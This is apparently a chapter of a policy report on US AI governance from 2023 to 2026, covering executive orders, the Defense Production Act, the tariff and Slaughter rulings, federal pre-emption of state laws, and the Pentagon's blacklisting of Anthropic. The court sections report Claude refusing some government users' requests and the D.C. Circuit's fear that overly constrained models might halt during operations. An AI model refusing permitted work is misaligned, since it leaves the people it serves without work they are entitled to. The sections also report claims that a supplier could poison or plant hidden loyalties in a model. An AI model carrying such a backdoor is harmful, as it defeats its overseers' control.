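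Leaders can do great harm within the law as well. An American president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and a leader whose party controls parliament can change the law. A perfectly law-abiding AI in the United States of the 1850s would have helped return escaped slaves to their owners, as the Fugitive Slave Act required, whereas many citizens refused. So it matters whether a government builds AI that only refuses to break the law or AI that also forces everyone else to obey it. The first kind takes some power away from a leader, while the second is close to the lock-in mechanism that Finnveden and colleagues described, and whoever wrote the laws it enforced could rule through it long after leaving office.

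## 2023 to 2026: AI policy by executive order and the courts' response

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so American presidents have made most of the country's AI policy by executive order, a written instruction from the president to officials of the executive branch. An order cannot create a new legal power, because the steel seizure case established that the president's power must come from the Constitution or a statute. The president can use an order to direct how a department uses the powers Congress has given it, what it studies, what it buys and which lawsuits it brings. An order can impose a duty on a private company only if an existing law lets the government do so.

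The next president can cancel an executive order by signing another one, without asking Congress. Regulations are harder to remove because making or repealing one usually requires a department to publish a proposal, consider public comments and justify the result. A statute lasts until Congress changes it. Orders therefore suit presidents who want quick results, but companies that dislike an order have a reason to wait for the next election.

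### Biden's order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Much of it directed departments to write guidance and reports, but section 4.2 required companies to report to the Commerce Department on "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could also have dangerous uses. Until the department set another threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations.

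By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each fragment of training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments of text would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. No model known at the time was that large.

Companies had to describe how they trained such a model, who held its weights (the trained parameters) and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The section did not let the government stop a training run or a release, even if the reported results were alarming.

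President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, he told officials to review everything they had done under it. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting regulation in September 2024 but had not finished it, so Trump did not need the slower procedure for repealing a regulation.

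Trump has since made AI policy in much the same way. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) lists several executive actions from his first year back in office, including an AI Action Plan in July 2025. His successor could drop these just as quickly, though some of their effects might remain. For example, a company cannot take back model weights it has already published.

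### What the Defense Production Act allows

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer industry for "national defense". Congress has since widened that term to include energy, homeland security and emergency preparedness. The fullest guide to applying the Act to AI is a memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024).

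Some of the Act's powers are clear. Under section 705 the president can demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey industries that matter to defence, including the AI industry in 1994. Title I lets the president make companies fill government contracts before others, as officials did with masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Title III provides subsidies and guaranteed purchases.

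Section 708 is less well known but could matter for safety. AI companies that agreed to pause work, or to limit the size of their training runs, might be breaking competition law. If the president approved the agreement under section 708, the companies would have a defence against an antitrust suit, but they would still have to join voluntarily.

Lawyers dispute whether section 705 could authorize the kind of reporting Biden wanted. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists objected that the Act exists to promote production, not to restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues find both arguments weak, because testing a product for safety is part of making it and section 705 does not require an emergency.

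They take a third objection more seriously. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas Biden wanted companies to keep reporting indefinitely in peacetime. President George H. W. Bush had complained in 1992 that even ordinary peacetime surveys under the section would intrude on business owners and workers. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

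The Act does not clearly let the president decide who may train or release a model. The closest power is in Title I, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. A president might try to reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order companies that did not meet them to prioritise other work. Bullock and colleagues say this would be a more aggressive use of Title I than any before it, and think it unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, even during the pandemic.

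Congress has always granted these powers for a limited period, most recently in 2019 for six years. A president who relies on them therefore needs Congress to keep renewing them. This gives legislators more control than they have over IEEPA, a 1977 emergency law with no end date.

### Other powers already in law

The memorandum examines more broadly whether a president could license AI chips and the training and release of models without a new statute. Its short answer is no, but it reviews every law that might authorize part of such a system, including some that its authors expect nobody to use.

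| Law | What it could do | Likelihood of use for this purpose, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Require reports, put government contracts first, pay subsidies | Reporting already in use; more uses reasonably likely |
| Export rules | Require a licence to send chips, software or data abroad | Already in use; more uses likely |
| IEEPA | Block dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency | Already in use; may go further |
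| Conditions on federal funding | Make safety rules part of a contract or grant | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission's consumer powers | Punish unfair or deceptive practices, study an industry | Possible for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
| Atomic Energy Act | Forbid disclosure of secret data on nuclear weapons | Somewhat unlikely without a new law |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 606(c) | Seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency | Unlikely |

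Most of the laws that officials readily use concern information, money or foreigners. Section 606(c) comes closest to letting a president shut down a dangerous system at home, but it is unclear whether the word "devices" in this 1934 law covers a modern data centre. A president facing a real emergency might use it anyway and let the courts decide afterwards.

### The tariff case

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court considered how far a president can extend an old statute to cover something new. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. In April 2025 he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and then to 125% the following day. Several small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court held by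 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

All six justices in the majority agreed that the statute's text does not authorize tariffs. IEEPA lets a president investigate, block, regulate or prohibit foreign transactions, among other things, but it does not mention tariffs. The government relied on the word "regulate". Chief Justice Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, and that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also applies the word to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would make part of the Act unconstitutional.

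Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett gave a second reason, the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. They pointed out that no previous president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century, and that far more money was at stake than in any earlier major questions case. They also refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text settled the case, so the part on major questions had only three votes and does not bind later courts.

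The doctrine still has force. The three dissenters, Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh, all applied it against the Biden administration in earlier cases about power stations and student debt. A scheme to license AI development inside the United States would resemble the policies in those cases more than a tariff, so six justices might vote to apply the doctrine against it.

A demand for reports under the Defense Production Act would probably survive a legal challenge, because the government has collected such information for decades and reporting places little burden on companies. A licensing system based on Title I would be new and enormously important, and those features made the three justices suspicious. But courts often defer to presidents in a crisis, and a judge might hesitate to block an order while a dangerous model was spreading.

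The ruling also left IEEPA's other powers intact. The statute uses the word "prohibit," so a president who banned a foreign company's AI service would have firmer textual support than Trump had for his tariffs. But the Act covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest, and it exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok in 2020. No court has settled whether the exemption covers an AI model's weights.

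The Court ruled more than ten months after the April tariffs were imposed, compared with 55 days after the steel mills were seized. An AI company could release several models in ten months.

### Washington against the states

State legislatures were passing AI laws while presidents issued executive orders. In August 2024 California's legislature approved a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models without regard to how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

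The California legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not overridden any governor's veto in more than four decades. Because so many leading AI companies are based in California, one governor had in effect decided the matter for users everywhere. A year later, he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

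Trump wanted the states to regulate AI much less. His order of December 11, 2025 provides for identifying burdensome state laws, challenging them in court, withholding money from states and overriding state laws with federal rules, according to Baker Botts' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*. A new AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department would bring the lawsuits. The money includes funding from a federal programme to extend broadband, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

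Lawsuits are clearly within the president's power, but the other methods depend on Congress. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law, and an executive order is neither. An agency can issue regulations that override, or pre-empt, state laws, but only on subjects Congress has put under the agency's control. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. Under Jackson's categories that vote counts against the president, though refusing to ban state laws is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than forbidding the president to act against them would be.

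Congress also controls federal spending. It may attach conditions to the money it gives states if the conditions are clear when a state accepts, relate to the purpose of the grant and are not coercive. A president may not add conditions that Congress never authorised. A federal appeals court ruled against Trump on that ground in 2018, after he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The administration can argue that Congress gave the Commerce Department some discretion over the broadband money, and that AI services need fast networks. The connection seems weak, since a state's rules on AI in hiring have little to do with building broadband networks.

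The first large lawsuit did not raise these questions. Colorado had passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that Trump's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On April 9, 2026, xAI, which Elon Musk founded, sued to stop the law before it took effect on June 30, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* recounts. The Justice Department joined the suit and argued, without relying on the executive order, that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between races and sexes while excusing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

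No court ruled on the administration's challenge to Colorado's AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while a request to block it was pending, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had repealed the law by July, although a new federal proposal still singled it out. A draft replacement, which Rocky Mountain Voice described before the repeal, would take effect in January 2027 and mainly give people a notice, an explanation and a chance of human review when AI helps decide on a job or loan. The administration got much of what it wanted, but Colorado's politicians had already postponed the law once, so they might have weakened it anyway.

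In August the Justice Department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban.

The order has not stopped states from acting. In July, Illinois passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of the largest developers. New York's attorney general has created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). In November, the Justice Department announced a separate task force on AI misuse. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes it as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

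Congress could end the dispute by passing a statute, and two drafts in 2026 offered similar bargains. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The three-year limit would at least make Congress revisit the question.

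Senators from both parties were negotiating a stronger draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would have supplied the licensing power that Bullock and colleagues could not find in existing law. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*). Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled. Neither draft had become law by early December, so state AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or the state changes them.

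### *Slaughter* and an independent AI regulator

If Congress does let the government block AI models, it will also have to decide who uses that power. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system under an "independent oversight body", and leaders of the AI industry told Congress they supported the idea. Such bodies usually had several commissioners who served fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect.

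The Supreme Court has probably ruled out an AI regulator whose leaders the president cannot remove at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, it held that Congress may not protect the commission's members from such dismissals. Under the Court's reasoning, an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, whether by writing binding rules, judging cases in-house or suing companies, and the president must be able to remove its leaders at will. An AI regulator that could refuse a licence would have great difficulty arguing that it did not use executive power.

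On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of central banking's "distinct historical tradition". According to Talking Points Memo, Barrett wrote that the two rulings were in "serious tension". An AI commission would have no comparable history to justify the same protection.

The majority argued that its rule keeps officials accountable, because they answer to the president and the president answers to the voters. This is close to Hamilton's argument that people should know whom to blame. Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on dismissing officials, and predicted "chaos" in the lower courts. Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that Congress gave these agencies broad powers on the understanding that they would be independent, and that a president would probably veto any attempt to take those powers back.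 Once again, 34 senators could be enough to sustain the veto, preserving a power that Congress might never have granted to agencies under the president's control.

MacCarthy (2026) thinks the ruling is wrong but changes little, as he writes in *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*. Presidents already picked the Federal Trade Commission's chair and filled its vacancies. But the ruling may matter more for AI, because there are only a few leading companies and a president may have strong feelings about each of them. A commissioner who opposed the president over one of these companies could now be fired for it.

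Congress still has some ways to restrain a commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree. If an AI commission had five members, with no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party could do nothing without at least one member of the other party. If the president dismissed both opposition members, the remaining three could not act. This would stop a president from using the commission against a disfavoured company, but it would also let a president who wanted no regulation easily prevent the commission from acting.

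Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, would have private auditors do much of the routine work, licensed and supervised by a federal agency. Auditors can pay more than the civil service and change their methods faster than an agency can change its rules. The president could not simply dismiss them, which Wilf-Townsend thinks matters more after the government's treatment of the AI company Anthropic in 2026. Their findings would also help outsiders judge an official claim that a model was too dangerous to release. Freedman makes a similar case in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, but he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification.

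Auditors can be captured too, by the companies that pay them. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India, where auditors chosen and paid by the factories systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common fund and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI audit law could copy this design, but the industry would have a strong incentive to lobby for the right to choose its own auditors.

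Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government would have to conduct national security reviews itself. Auditors could make it harder for a president to invent or ignore a danger, but officials the president can fire would still decide whether to block a model on security grounds.

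## February to September 2026: the Pentagon, Anthropic and the terms of military use

The Trump administration's clash with Anthropic began over the wording of a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms for military users prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions.

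### Two restrictions and a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

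Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two restrictions on different grounds. He thought current AI was too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, though he also thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. His objection to mass surveillance was more about the law. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The objection to autonomous weapons is a supplier's judgement about its own product, while the objection to surveillance is a political judgement about what the law ought to forbid, which a company has no special standing to make.

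Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that together the threats implied Claude was both dangerous and essential, and he refused the terms on February 26.

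At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres it depends on. But the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

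Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. The designation was based on a memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the contract's maximum value. The argument was over what the government could do to a company that refused its terms, beyond no longer buying from it. Hardly anyone denied that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier.

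### Luckey's argument from democracy

Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, defended their position more carefully in a post that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes. He asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military.

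Luckey mainly argued that simple-sounding restrictions contain policy questions. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous and as defence, including whether it is defensive to protect a ship during an attack on someone else. A company that writes such a term will have some say in those decisions, and voters cannot remove its executives.

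Some evidence suggests that this was a practical problem. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. In an emergency, that could leave a general waiting for an executive to answer. But the Pentagon would have had to call only about the two prohibited uses, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any wider role.

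Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, replied to Luckey in an episode recorded on March 25. He accepted that a government might reasonably drop a supplier whose conditions were inconvenient, but said that a supplier may also refuse to supply. He argued that a state that threatens people with crushing retaliation unless they work on projects they oppose is behaving like China or North Korea. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, partly agrees. He writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks a supplier of vital AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

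Luckey gives the military a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms, but his argument does not show that Anthropic had to accept the military's. Wiblin's reply is strongest when the government can buy from another company. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, but until shortly before the dispute Claude had been the only leading model available for classified work. If only one company had a system that the country needed to defend itself, its refusal to sell would effectively decide the matter for everyone, and Luckey's objection would be much stronger.

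Wiblin also cited a poll of Americans by YouGov and *The Economist* in which people who wanted AI companies to limit what the military does with their products outnumbered those who wanted no such limits by nearly two to one. The poll makes it harder to claim that Hegseth was simply carrying out the public's wishes. But people who wanted limits might have preferred Congress to set them, and a poll does not give a company the authority that voters give to a legislature.

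### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agreed with Luckey but also made a separate argument that does not depend on democracy. He thinks international law means little because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. The United States can bomb Iran, but it cannot safely bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned that if AI becomes that important, a company that controls it and sets conditions on its use is building power that could rival the army's, which no state will tolerate. He concluded that if Anthropic did not accept a subordinate position, the government would destroy it or remove Amodei.

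Thompson's argument, like Weber's definition of the state by its monopoly of legitimate force, describes how states behave, not whether they are right to. Wiblin's main reply is that Thompson slid from describing this behavior to justifying it. A government may predictably crush a company and still be wrong to do so. Thompson's argument would also apply to a dictator, so it cannot explain why elected leaders in particular should have the last word.

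Wiblin also doubted that this fear explained the government's actions. If officials had thought private companies were building something like nuclear weapons, they would presumably have tried to control the whole industry, asked Congress for new powers and guarded the designs against theft. Instead they punished one company over a contract and gave its main rival a deal on the same day. Thompson conceded that current models were nowhere near rivalling the military, and that Hegseth's order to contractors seemed to go beyond the law.

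Thompson's argument was partly right as a prediction, because the government did try to do Anthropic serious harm. But he treated the state as a single actor, when different parts of it had different aims. Michael kept negotiating after he had called the company a threat, and by mid-April senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos. By then a federal judge had also suspended the measures against the company, and the government obeyed her even though it had far more force than she did.

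The argument may matter more in future, because it gets stronger as AI systems become more capable. It then supports laws that cover every company able to build such systems, whatever the company's views on surveillance.

### The president and Congress

Luckey's phrase "our elected leaders" includes Congress as well as the president. Trump and Hegseth had acted, but Congress had passed no law on either of the disputed uses of AI. Neither man mentioned Congress in his post, and Trump wrote that the decision belonged to him and "the tremendous leaders I appoint".

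"All lawful uses" gives the president more power than it seems to. The phrase holds the military to any rules Congress has set, but where there are none, it allows whatever the executive branch believes existing law permits, including Amodei's example of analysing purchased records. The government can get those records without a warrant largely because Congress wrote its privacy laws before anyone could analyse so much data easily. Thompson shared this concern. He wrote that many apparent protections against surveillance came only from the effort it used to take, which AI removes. He proposed new laws and better oversight, so that a company executive like Amodei would not have to decide.

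Congress could settle both questions through its power to make rules for the armed forces. It could ban mass surveillance with AI, whichever company supplies the model, or forbid suppliers from imposing their own limits. A contract is a poor substitute for either law because it binds only one supplier, and the government can sign with another within hours. But until Congress acts, a supplier's terms and officials' own restraint may be the only limits on lawful but dangerous uses. Wiblin suggested that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such terms as a check on less scrupulous successors.

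The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who used to want government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin answered that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. The comparison is fair, but it depends on the fire chief breaking the law. People who accept a leader's authority only when they like the result do not really accept it. Wiblin's answer therefore depended largely on whether Hegseth had stayed within the powers Congress gave him, which two courts had to decide.

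### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. One lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. Anthropic challenged its exclusion under this law in San Francisco, along with Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

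Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures before her on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant something harmful in it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this to mean secret attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

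Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the summer the government had stopped relying on that claim, and it did not dispute evidence that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and decides when to install it. She found that any AI supplier could in theory plant something harmful, and that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public.

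The fear of hidden behaviour has some basis, since tests might miss the kind of secret loyalties that Forethought's researchers warned about. But the fear applies equally to suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms, because a company planning sabotage would also have had good reason to sign without objecting.

Lin's most important finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove this kind of retaliation under the First Amendment, a company has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

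Lin found the motive in what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk grew when the company started behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have been enough on its own. But the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials had praised Claude and given the company a top secret clearance. Hegseth's threat to compel the supply of Claude, Michael's email about a deal and the later talks about Mythos were also inconsistent with the government fearing sabotage.

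The procedure was also unlawful. Lin held that the government should have given an American company notice and a chance to respond before blacklisting it, because nothing suggested an emergency. Congress had required the secretary to explain to its committees why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth's letters to them did not discuss any. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no law authorised the order that contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

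Anthropic cited the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found that the company had not shown this clearly enough. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliation and denied Anthropic a fair process, but she did not rule that presidents can never give such an order. She also left the Pentagon free to use a different supplier.

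### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during the war with Iran, which had begun the day after Hegseth's announcement.

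On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk of the kind the Act covers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

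Katsas rejected the claim of retaliation. In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. He concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks, and Judge Neomi Rao joined his opinion.

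The two rulings differ partly because they applied different statutes. The 2018 Act covers interference by "any person", whereas the older law requires an "adversary", so the government could win under the 2018 Act without showing that Anthropic was hostile. The D.C. Circuit's case was also narrower, covering only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain and not the government-wide ban or the order to contractors.

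But the judges also drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. One refusal the government complained about involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave it little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas thought such refusals showed that the company's restrictions could interfere with official work. Lin looked for evidence of bad intent and found none, but the majority thought a model could endanger an operation without anyone intending it.

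The majority is right that soldiers are in danger if a system they depend on refuses an order at the wrong moment, whatever its maker's motives. The Pentagon should not have to use a model it distrusts. But the majority's reasoning is less convincing as an explanation of what happened in February, because such a refusal comes from the way Anthropic trains Claude, and a new contract would not retrain it. Lin noted that even on the government's account, accepting the terms would not have removed the danger of tampering. Katsas partly answered this at the hearing in May, when he said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". A supplier that insists on limits now might build them into its next model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the same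 hearing, but that is true of its competitors too.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about whether Anthropic fits the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* summary. At the hearing, she had said she could see no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Henderson is a Republican appointee, as are Katsas and Rao, whom Trump appointed, so the split was not simply partisan.

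The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) that the majority widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors unsure what might get them excluded. That worry seems reasonable. If an openly stated contract term can make a supplier a security risk, a secretary can threaten exclusion in almost any serious negotiation, and Congress's definition no longer limits the power much.

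| Measure against Anthropic | Legal basis | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | The president's control of the executive branch | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | None, as the government conceded | Lin struck it down |
| Exclusion from national security systems | The older procurement law | Lin struck it down |
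| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | The 2018 Act | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

So the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in the rest of their business.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He noted that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major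 cases since 2018.

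## June to December 2026: the US government's control over model releases

Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos, from general release in April. While the courts were considering the company's case against the Pentagon, the model's hacking skill convinced other officials that the government should see such systems before the public did. Some compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The White House shelved a draft executive order in May, and President Trump signed a new version on June 2. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing.

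The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

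Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of Fable's release several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

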